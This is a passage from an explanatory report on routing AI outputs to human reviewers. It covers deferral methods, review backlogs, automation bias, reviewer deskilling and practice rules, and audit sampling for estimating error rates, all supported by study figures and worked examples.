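| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| CoDoC, deferring to two readers | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

Deferring to two readers matched ordinary double reading in cancer detection with a third of the work. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives, though the specificities in the table imply about 20%. They also describe deferring to a single reader as more accurate than double reading. It cleared more healthy women but found 64.4% of cancers, compared with 67.6% for double reading, a difference of about 13 cancers.

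On US breast scans with a different model, CoDoC raised specificity from the radiologists' 84.5% to 90.9% and reduced human readings by 53%. Sensitivity stayed at 96.7%, but the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so one more missed cancer would have lowered it by three points.

The team also tested five commercial models that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using data on 23,954 people in Dhaka. All five were more accurate than the radiologists. Deferral still improved three of them, raising specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points, because the radiologists did better than the model on cases with certain scores. It did not improve the two best models. The router could hardly improve on those two even when the team gave it an unfair advantage by letting it learn from the test cases and use up to ten ranges of scores. An organisation can run the same check before paying for a router.

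All of these results are retrospective. Clinicians had read the images during earlier work, and CoDoC "deferred" by looking up their readings. In real use, clinicians would see a more difficult mix of scans, which could change their accuracy. Google DeepMind (2023) refers to "hypothetical medical settings", and Dvijotham and colleagues call for prospective studies.

### When cases arrive faster than experts can review them

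CoDoC assumes that a clinician is available for every case it defers. Suppose the letter-writing system in the earlier example produces 2,000 letters a day. Its verifier flags 270 of them (13.5%), but the experts can review only 240, so the backlog grows by 30 letters a day.

| End of day | Letters waiting | Wait for the next letter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | An eighth of a day |
| 10 | 300 | 1.25 days |
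| 20 | 600 | 2.5 days |
| 60 | 1,800 | 7.5 days |

The backlog grows until the organisation adds reviewers or flags fewer letters. To keep it steady, the router would have to release 30 flagged letters a day unread. If it picked them at random, they would include about nine wrong letters, of which reviewers would have caught six. If it could pick letters with a 5% chance of error, it would release about one error a day that reviewers would have caught.

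*To Defer or Not to Defer?* counts congestion as part of the cost of deferral and proves that the best cut-off changes with the backlog and the time left. Suppose each waiting letter costs an amount *h* per period, and the experts finish a review in any period with probability *μ*. If no more letters arrive, adding one to a queue of *b* raises the total waiting cost by *h*(*b* + 1)/*μ*. With *h* = $1 and *μ* = 0.8, this is $10 behind seven other letters and $40 behind 31. The paper assumes that experts are always right. On that assumption, and at the earlier prices of $20 a review and $2,000 an error, the cut-off rises from 1% with no waiting cost to 1.5% behind seven letters and 3% behind 31. If more letters arrive later, the cost of adding one is usually higher, because it makes them wait longer too.

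Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study a more extreme shortage. They cite figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. Platforms commonly set two fixed thresholds for predicted harm. They automatically remove posts above the upper threshold, keep posts below the lower one, and send the rest to human reviewers.

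Lykouris and Weng identify two faults in this rule. First, its fixed thresholds don't adjust to the number of posts and reviewers, so the queue overflows on busy days and reviewers have spare time on quiet ones. Second, average harm is a poor guide to the value of a review. Suppose half the posts of one type do 0.1 units of harm per hour and the other half do 0.1 units of good. The average is zero, so this type is borderline. In another type, 90% of posts do 1 unit of good per hour and 10% do 4 units of harm. The average is 0.5 units of good, so this type looks safe. But keeping all of its posts causes an avoidable loss of 0.4 units per post per hour, against 0.05 for the borderline type, so review is eight times as valuable for the type that looks safe.

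Their own method, BACID, admits a post to review only if the loss that a review could avoid outweighs the delay it would add. It estimates the avoidable loss over the time the post will be visible, and the delay from the number of posts of the same type already waiting. If posts stay visible for 48 hours, the avoidable losses in the example are 2.4 for a borderline post and 19.2 for one that looks safe. With ten posts of each type waiting, and equal weight on loss and delay, BACID would admit only the post that looks safe. It would admit a borderline post only if two or fewer of that type were waiting.

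Lykouris and Weng prove that if posts stay visible four times as long, their upper limit on BACID's average excess loss only doubles, while the loss from relying on AI alone can quadruple. In simulations, BACID did much better than rules that ignore congestion. Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers always see a post's true harm, and they did not test the method on a live platform.

### What happens while a case waits

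How much a delay matters depends on what the system does with a case in the meantime. In Lykouris and Weng's model, the AI keeps or removes each post at once, and its decision stands until a person reviews it, so a harmful post that it keeps goes on doing harm until then. If the post's audience is spread evenly over 48 hours, a review after 36 hours prevents only a quarter of the harm.

A flagged referral letter isn't sent until someone approves it, but a patient with chest pain might be better off with a slightly faulty letter today than a perfect one in 7.5 days. A patient waiting for a prescription renewal may run out of tablets. The organisation therefore has to decide in advance how long each kind of case can wait and what happens if no expert has reached it by then.

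Reviewing urgent cases first helps those patients but doesn't remove the overload. If 90 of the 270 flagged letters are urgent and are reviewed first, the experts have time for only 150 of the 180 routine ones. The backlog still grows by 30 letters a day, all of them routine. After ten days, a new routine letter waits two days instead of 1.25. BACID instead chooses the next post from the type with the most posts waiting, after adjusting for how long that type takes to review.

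Limits on each expert's workload also affect who should get a case. Suppose a cardiologist is right on 97% of heart letters and 90% of skin letters, and a general practitioner is right on 85% and 88%. With 100 letters of each kind, a router that picked the more accurate doctor for each letter would send all 200 to the cardiologist. But if each doctor can review only 100, the cardiologist should take the heart letters and the general practitioner the skin letters. They then get 185 letters right, against 175 if they swap.

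Early methods for assigning cases under workload limits used accuracy estimates made in advance. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) presents a method that instead learns during use how well each person or model performs, while keeping each one's share of the work within a long-run limit.

### Finding out what each expert is good at

These methods depend on knowing how accurate each expert is on each kind of case, and few organisations have enough labelled cases to measure that. If an expert gets 45 of 50 cases right, the 95% confidence interval for her true accuracy runs from about 78% to 97%. Estimating accuracy even this roughly for 20 experts on five kinds of case would take 5,000 labelled reviews.

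One solution is to have the expert label some cases and predict the rest. Mozannar and Sontag had expert answers for only 5,000 photographs, so they trained a program to predict where the expert would be wrong on another 50,000. The resulting system was right 96.3% of the time and left 52% of the photographs to the model. Separate training was right 95.1% of the time, about the same as the expert alone, though it left 79% of the photographs to the model.

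Everyday use also produces expert labels only for the cases the router defers. If early results make the model look better than it is on some kind of case, the router stops deferring those cases, and no new labels arrive to correct the error. The method in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* assumes the model's accuracy is low until completed reviews show otherwise, so the router defers more at first. Lykouris and Weng reserve one place in the queue for a post whose label would improve later decisions, even if the post doesn't need review.

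Staff changes make old labels less useful. Schedules vary, and a new doctor has no record. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses routing when the available experts change. A simpler approach is to estimate the accuracy of a group, as CoDoC does, although a group average can't show which doctor should get a heart letter. CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every UK reader whose opinions it had not learned from. When Dvijotham and colleagues moved it to a new US population, 40 local cases were enough for it to beat both the model and the clinicians.

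A system with good experts can still be unfair. Mozannar and Sontag tested routers on tweets, with a simulated expert who was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. The share of harmless tweets flagged differed between the two groups by 0.226 for the model alone, 0.03 for the expert, and 0.449 when a router chose between them by comparing confidence. The gap can widen if the router sends mostly one group's tweets to the expert and leaves the other group's with the model.

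Disagreement among experts is harder to handle, because the training loss requires a right answer for every case. CoDoC could use biopsies and laboratory tests, but there is no equivalent for contract clauses or jokes. If one senior expert supplies the answers, the router learns to favour colleagues who agree with that expert. If a majority vote supplies them, a specialist who is right when the others are wrong is marked wrong, and the router sends her fewer of the cases she understands best. Before training a router on such cases, an organisation has to decide whose judgement counts as correct for each kind of case.

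## How many errors expert reviewers catch, and how they keep the skill

Sending a case to the right expert prevents harm only if that expert notices what is wrong with it. The examples so far have assumed that reviewers catch 70% of the errors in the cases they review, but few organisations know their real figure. They usually record only who approved each output, which doesn't show whether the reviewer checked every dose or just clicked the button.

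Suppose two doctors each review 100 letters, five of them wrong. The first reads closely, rejects four of the wrong letters and signs the remaining 96. The second signs all 100 without reading them. The first doctor's catch rate is 80% and the second's is zero, yet they differ by only four signatures. The second doctor's decisions are still right 95% of the time, because 95 of the letters were correct.

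### Following wrong advice and missing what the tool missed

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself. It leads people to follow the system's wrong advice and to overlook problems that the system didn't flag. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which traced over-reliance on automation to the way people divide their attention.

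*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on the effect of wrong advice. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but more than half of their ratings were still wrong after bad advice.

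Sánchez also reports an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases unaided. Similarly, if a verifier flags a doubtful dose in a referral letter, the doctor reviewing it might correct the dose but not notice that the letter omits an allergy.

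A randomised trial from 2025 tested whether doctors who had studied the weaknesses of language models would still follow bad advice from one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for the 22 physicians in the control group and deliberately put errors into three of the six for the other 22.

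| Outcome | Unaltered advice | Errors in half the advice | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% interval −19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases. If the planted errors did no harm in the three unaltered cases, the reasoning score in the other three fell by about 28 points. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Sánchez points out that the trial had no group of untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the course helped. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but a newer one would not necessarily have changed the result, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. Better models give wrong advice less often, but that doesn't make a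 given piece of wrong advice easier to recognise.

In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

### Rare errors and short deadlines

Errors were far more common in these experiments than they should be in a deployed system. Rarer errors do less total harm, but reviewers may catch a smaller share of them.

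*Signal detection theory*, a standard model of how people and instruments tell two kinds of case apart, explains why. A reviewer judges how suspicious each letter looks and rejects those above some threshold. Wrong letters look more suspicious on average than correct ones, and *d′* ("d-prime") is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations. More skilled reviewers have a higher *d′*. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also rejects more correct letters.

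If a share *p* of letters is wrong, a reviewer can minimize wrong decisions by setting the threshold at *d′*/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*d′*, measured from the average for correct letters. The threshold rises as errors become rarer. The table shows the results for a reviewer with a *d′* of 2.

| Share of letters that are wrong | Errors caught | Correct letters rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
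| 30% | 72% | 8% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. When only one letter in a hundred is wrong, a slightly odd letter is probably fine, so she lets it through. Real experts usually consider a missed error worse than a false alarm, so they would catch more errors than the table shows, but their threshold for flagging a letter should still rise as errors become rarer.

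This gives routing an advantage that the earlier calculation left out. In the example of 10,000 letters, 5% of all letters are wrong, but 30% of those in the review queue are. Full review left fewer errors than routing when the catch rate was 70% for both. With the catch rates in the table, full review would leave about 340 errors and routing about 212. This comparison assumes that errors in the queue are as easy to spot as errors in general.

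*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted observations. Pathologists lost accuracy in 32 observations (0.6%), and 12 of these met a strict definition of harm from adopting wrong advice. The rate is low largely because the model was right 98% of the time. The 12 harmful cases are a tenth of the 120 wrong predictions, and the count excludes cases the pathologist would have misjudged without AI.

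Time pressure may affect the size of mistakes more than their number. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, saw an AI's estimate and could then revise their own. It mattered most whether the percentage was above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts switched sides to agree with the AI, and 38 of those switches replaced a right judgement with a wrong one. These wrong switches made up about 7% of assessments both with and without time pressure, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth when time was short. Too little data remained for formal tests, so the pattern is only suggestive.

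### When experts and AI do better together

An organisation that adds an expert to an AI system usually expects the pair to outperform either one alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by combining 370 results from 106 experiments, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table gives the average differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations. A positive value means the combination did better.

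| Experiments | Combination compared with | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| All | The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People were better than AI | The better of the two | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI was better than people | The better of the two | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing between options | The better of the two | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
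| Creating content | The better of the two | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

AI helped people, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was 73% accurate on each task. People identified 81% of birds correctly on their own and 90% with the AI. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% with the AI, which was four points below the AI alone.

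The experiments all appeared before July 2023, and their results varied widely. Participants ranged from doctors to online workers. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, whereas routing sends experts only the doubtful cases. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

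Later trials with physicians fit the same pattern. Sánchez reports one by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. As models improve, AI will outperform reviewers on more tasks, and giving a reviewer the final say over every output could then lower average accuracy. However, average accuracy counts all errors equally, so a reviewer who introduces several small errors but stops one fatal dose may still be worth having.

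Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference in the meta-analysis. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that most experiments gave participants no chance to find out when the AI was reliable. Human–AI combinations tended to do better in studies that told participants whether their decisions had been right. Explanations were associated with better results when participants also received this feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. The reanalysis compared different studies, so other differences between them may explain the pattern. But an organisation that already learns which outputs were wrong can give reviewers this feedback at little cost.

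### Judging first and checking the source

Evidence is mixed on whether reviewers are less biased by a model's answer when they reach their own judgement first. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies, by Liu and colleagues, that found evidence against judging first. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one party handed over to the other. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave their own estimates first and still abandoned 38 correct judgements.

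A recorded first judgement is useful for measurement because it shows when the AI has changed a reviewer's mind and in which direction. But if forming an independent view of a letter adds fifteen minutes to a fifteen-minute review, the 1,350 letters in the example take 675 hours instead of 338. A quicker version limits the first judgement to the riskiest detail. For instance, the practitioner could enter the dose of a heart drug from the patient's record before seeing the draft.

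Reviewers can also check the AI's answer against the sources it cites. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied this with CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each. They then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones.

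The effect of the sources depended on whether CORA was right:

| Situation | No source seemed to support CORA | At least one source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Physicians were much more likely to accept a wrong answer when sources seemed to support it. The second row covers only 48 decisions, and the questions where a source seemed to support a wrong answer may have been harder. The physicians were still right to take the sources seriously, because CORA's answer was correct for 92.9% of questions where most raters found a supporting source and 65.8% of the rest.

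Judging by the study's counts, CORA alone was right about 87% of the time, more often than the physicians who used it. This fits the results of Vaccaro and colleagues for tasks that AI does better than people. The method needs a good collection of sources as well as the reviewer's reading time. CORA's search found enough evidence for only 45.5% of the questions in the set the researchers sampled from.

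A model's own explanation is a poor substitute for a source. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the harm. Evidence also has to be quick to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. A radiologist needs only seconds to look at a region that a tool has marked, but checking a proposed diagnosis can require the same reasoning as making it.

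Another approach is to warn reviewers about particular cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The warning requires three more model calls per case and no expert time until a reviewer acts on it. But the researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's advice, so the other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. The traffic light would probably be less useful for mistakes that models share.

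### Planting errors and limiting volume

An organisation can measure its own catch rate, which none of these remedies does, by planting known errors among the outputs that experts review and counting how many the experts find. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend this when natural errors are too rare. Software developers already check their tests by planting faults in code, and nuclear plants test reactor operators with simulated emergencies.

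The test needs correct outputs too, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. It also needs enough errors to estimate the catch rate precisely. If reviewers catch 70 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 60% to 79%, compared with about 51% to 85% if they catch 21 of 30. A separate test with 100 wrong letters and 100 correct ones would take each reviewer 50 hours at fifteen minutes a letter. Hiding 27 planted errors in each queue of 1,350 letters adds only 2% to the work and yields about 100 results after four queues. However, those results describe the team as a whole, and the system must block any planted error that a reviewer approves before it reaches a patient.

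Planted errors test reviewers only on the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. They may also raise the catch rate, because they make errors more common. According to the table, for a *d′* of 2, planting enough errors to raise their share from 1% to 5% would increase the catch rate from 10% to 32%. Reviewers would catch more of the real errors too, but only while the planting continued. An organisation that measured 32% and then stopped planting would overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch.

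Limiting how many outputs each expert reviews has the least direct evidence behind it. Sánchez cites research showing that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads, but *Stuck on Suggestions* reports only descriptive results on time pressure and did not test a daily limit. The cost is easier to estimate. In the earlier backlog example, experts reviewed 240 letters a day, about 71 of them wrong. Giving experts twenty minutes a letter instead of fifteen would raise the cost by a third, or $1,600 a day at the earlier price of $20 a review. With errors at $2,000 each, the limit would pay for itself if the experts caught one more error a day, but a test with 100 planted errors couldn't detect a gain that small.

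### Whether experts lose the skill to work unaided

Reviewers who rely on an automated check may get worse at finding errors without it. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the screen as the doctor examines the bowel. A standard quality measure is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

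Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Sánchez reports that the detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate was still lower after the researchers adjusted for other recorded differences.

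An observational study like this can show that detection fell, but not that using AI caused the fall. Patients examined without AI in the later months may have had fewer adenomas, for example because doctors used AI for those who seemed most at risk. The season, staff workload or the effort doctors put into unaided examinations could also have changed. Even if AI was the cause, the study can't show whether the doctors lost skill or merely paid less attention when the screen had no markers, or how long the effect lasts. A stronger design would introduce the tool at different centres in random order and compare unaided detection between centres that already had it and those still waiting for it.

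A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
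|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before AI. But the trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss, and some did very few examinations in the last phase.

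The two studies also measured unaided work under different conditions. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some of their colonoscopies, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill might fade once doctors work without AI again. Even a temporary loss would matter to an organisation whose verifier has just failed, because it needs unaided skill immediately.

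### How a better checker can leave a weaker backup

Gan and Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University and a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, model an organisation with a checker that usually works but sometimes becomes unavailable. The organisation knows when this happens. Its staff also check for errors, but their skill fades by 15% each period unless they train or practise, both of which cost money. The organisation chooses the amount of training and practice that minimises its total cost, including all the harm from missed errors.

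The model adds up the evidence from people and the checker in units of *d′* squared:

*d′*² = 0.25 + *K* + *C*

Here 0.25 is what a person without specific training contributes, *K* is the skill staff have gained from training and practice, and *C* is the checker's contribution, which drops to zero when the checker fails. Gan and Gan hold the false-alarm rate at 5%, so the share of errors detected is Φ(*d′* − 1.645), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*.

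The comparison covers three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker. Each has had a working checker for a long time and has adjusted its training accordingly.

| Checker's contribution (*C*) | Routine work kept for practice | Skill (*K*) | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Detection 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
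| 6.25 | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| 16 | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, *d′*² is 0.25 + 0.48 + 16 = 16.73, so *d′* is 4.09 and detection is 99.3%. If that checker fails, *d′*² drops to 0.73 and detection to 21.5%. If the weakest checker fails, *d′*² is still 5.37 and detection is 75.0%, because the staff have kept much more skill.

The organisation with the best checker lets skill decline because extra skill adds little while the checker works. Starting from a skill of 0.48, one more unit would raise detection by about 10 percentage points alongside the weakest checker but by only 0.2 points alongside the best one. It would add about 16 points without any checker, but a working checker has only a 3% chance of failing in the next period, so the organisation has good reason to save the money. Over many periods it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with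 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. During checker failures, though, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%.

All these figures come from a simulation with parameters that Gan and Gan chose for illustration. They are not measurements from any workplace, and the colonoscopy results don't confirm the mechanism. The result also depends on several assumptions:

- People and the checker contribute independent evidence, so that one can replace the other. If a better checker made expert judgement more valuable, the organisation might invest more in skill.
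- Human skill adds something even while the checker works. If it mattered only during failures, improving the checker would not by itself reduce its value.
- Errors are equally common whether or not the checker works. A software change that disabled the checker and introduced new errors would make the failure worse.
- Staff use the checker's evidence fully and correctly. The model leaves out automation bias.

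An organisation can avoid the weak backup by setting a minimum share of errors that staff must detect when the checker fails, and keeping them skilled enough to meet it. In the illustration, a minimum of 50% costs nothing extra with the two weaker checkers and about 15% more with the best one. Staff can also detect more errors by accepting more false alarms. If staff working with the best checker raised their false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% when it failed, they would immediately detect 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%.

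Promising to retrain staff after a failure doesn't protect the decisions they make before the training takes effect. Suppose they need a skill level of at least 1, skill fades by 10% per period, and new training takes four periods to work. Staff who start at 1 fall below the minimum in the next period. To stay at or above it until the training works, they have to start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.37.

Expert skill may not be enough if the verifier in a routed system fails, because the verifier limits how much the experts have to read. In the backlog example, the system produced 2,000 letters a day and the experts could review 240. Without the verifier, even fully practised experts could check only 12% of the letters, so the organisation would have to hold back the rest or release them unchecked.

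### Practice rules for pilots and reactor operators

Some professions that depend on automation already require regular practice. In the United States, an airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in a type of aircraft within the previous 90 days to fly it. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before working independently again. Every year, operators also take an operating test and practise responding to specified emergencies.

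The reactor rules are closer to what a reviewer of AI outputs needs, because they require tests of performance as well as a count of practice. A count alone can fail to show whether people have kept the skills they need. In a simulator study that Gan and Gan cite, pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. The Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly manually more often, but government auditors found in 2016 that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often they did.

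Among 126 airline pilots, recent flying predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total flight experience did. This suggests that a senior physician who has spent two years approving AI drafts may need practice as much as a junior colleague. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign competent people to oversee them, but Gan and Gan observe that it doesn't specify how those people should stay competent when AI does the routine work.

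Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor rules for reviewers, with a minimum amount of unaided checking, a periodic test on cases with known answers, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. The right amount of practice depends on the detection rate the organisation wants during a failure. As a rough estimate, a practitioner who checked 20 letters a month without the verifier, at fifteen minutes each, would spend 60 hours a year. An annual test of 200 letters would add 50 hours, for a total of 110 hours, or about 6% of an 1,800-hour working year.

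## Measuring errors in outputs that no expert reviewed

Reviewers can catch errors only in the outputs they see, so if experts see only flagged outputs, nobody observes the verifier miss rate. In the example of 10,000 letters, the verifier releases 8,650, of which 100 (about 1.2%) are wrong, but experts cannot learn this from the review queue. Suppose instead that 1,000 letters were wrong and the verifier missed 600 of them. With a slightly higher false-alarm rate, experts would still see 1,350 letters, 400 of them wrong, but 6.9% of the released letters would be wrong.

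An organisation can tell these two situations apart only by checking an audit sample or waiting for later events, such as a call from a cardiologist who received the wrong dose.

### How many released outputs to check

If a share *r* of released letters is wrong, the chance that *n* random checks find no error is (1 − *r*)^*n*. For *r* = 1%, this chance first drops below 5% at *n* = 299. So if experts check 299 random letters and find no errors, the organisation can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. Dividing three by the claimed limit gives approximately the number of checks needed, here 300. The table also shows how many checks the same claim requires if experts find one or two errors, and how long an audit that finds no errors takes at five minutes a letter.

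| Error rate to rule out | Checks, no errors found | Checks, one error found | Checks, two errors found | Expert hours, no errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 5 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 250 |

An organisation that releases ten million letters needs the same 299 checks as one that releases 10,000, so experts check a smaller share of the letters as the system grows. But showing that the error rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many checks. To show that fewer than one letter in 10,000 is wrong, experts would have to check 29,956 letters without finding an error, which is more letters than the system in the example releases.

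A good system can fail a small audit. If the true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, the system has only a 22% chance of passing an audit that requires no errors in 299 letters. An audit of 1,049 letters that allows up to five errors supports the same claim, and the system would pass it 57% of the time. The organisation should choose its plan before it starts, because extending an audit whenever the system is failing gives a bad system extra chances to pass.

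These figures are correct only if auditors notice every error. If they catch only 70%, as the reviewers in the example do, finding no errors in 299 letters shows only that the error rate is below about 1.4%. Showing that it is below 1% then takes 427 letters with no errors found. Having two people read each letter would help, though they may overlook the same errors.

To estimate the verifier's miss rate, the organisation has to combine the audit with records from the review queue. Suppose experts check 1,000 released letters and find 12 wrong. That suggests about 104 wrong letters among the 8,650 released, with a 95% confidence interval from about 54 to 181. Reviewers corrected 280 letters in the queue. If they catch 70% of planted errors in tests, the queue held about 400 wrong letters. The verifier therefore missed about 104 of 504, or 21%. Even if the 70% is exact, the true figure could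 be from 12% to 31%. Ignoring the reviewers' own misses would inflate the estimate to 27%.

### Sampling risky groups more heavily

A simple random audit mostly checks letters that are almost certainly correct. Suppose that 1,000 of the released letters concern heart drugs and 60 of them are wrong, while only 40 of the other 7,650 are wrong. A random audit of 500 letters would include about 58 heart letters. *Stratified sampling* draws a chosen number from each group. For the most precise overall estimate, that number should be proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its errors, which gives about 150 heart letters and 350 others. This audit is as precise as a simple random audit of about 690 letters, and it provides much more information about the heart letters.

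The organisation then has to weight each group's error rate by its share of all released letters. Without weighting, the roughly 11 errors in the 500 audited letters would give a rate of 2.2%, nearly twice the true rate, because heart letters are overrepresented in the sample.

Nobody knows the groups' error rates before the audit, but a judge's verdicts can provide a first guess. Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026) describe software from Emerton Data that allocates checks this way in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*. They recommend collecting at least 50 expert labels per group, because the standard confidence interval formulas become unreliable with fewer.

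Stratifying improves the overall estimate, but making a separate claim about each group multiplies the number of outputs experts must check, as separate cut-offs do. To claim with 95% confidence that all ten groups have error rates below 1%, experts would need to check 528 outputs per group, or 5,280 in total, and find no errors.

### Correcting a judge's scores

Experts may need to label fewer outputs if a language model has already judged all of them. The judge's raw pass rate isn't a reliable estimate of the outputs' accuracy, because the judge rejects some correct outputs and passes some wrong ones. A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of correct outputs that it passes (one minus its false-alarm rate), and its *specificity* is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects (one minus its miss rate).

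The outputs that pass are the correct ones that the judge recognises and the wrong ones that it misses:

pass rate = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for accuracy gives

accuracy = (pass rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 90% of letters and has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%. The true accuracy is then 0.60/0.65, or about 92.3%. The raw pass rate is too low because the judge rejects more correct letters than it passes wrong ones. If only 70% of letters were correct, the same judge would pass 75.5%, and the raw pass rate would be too high.

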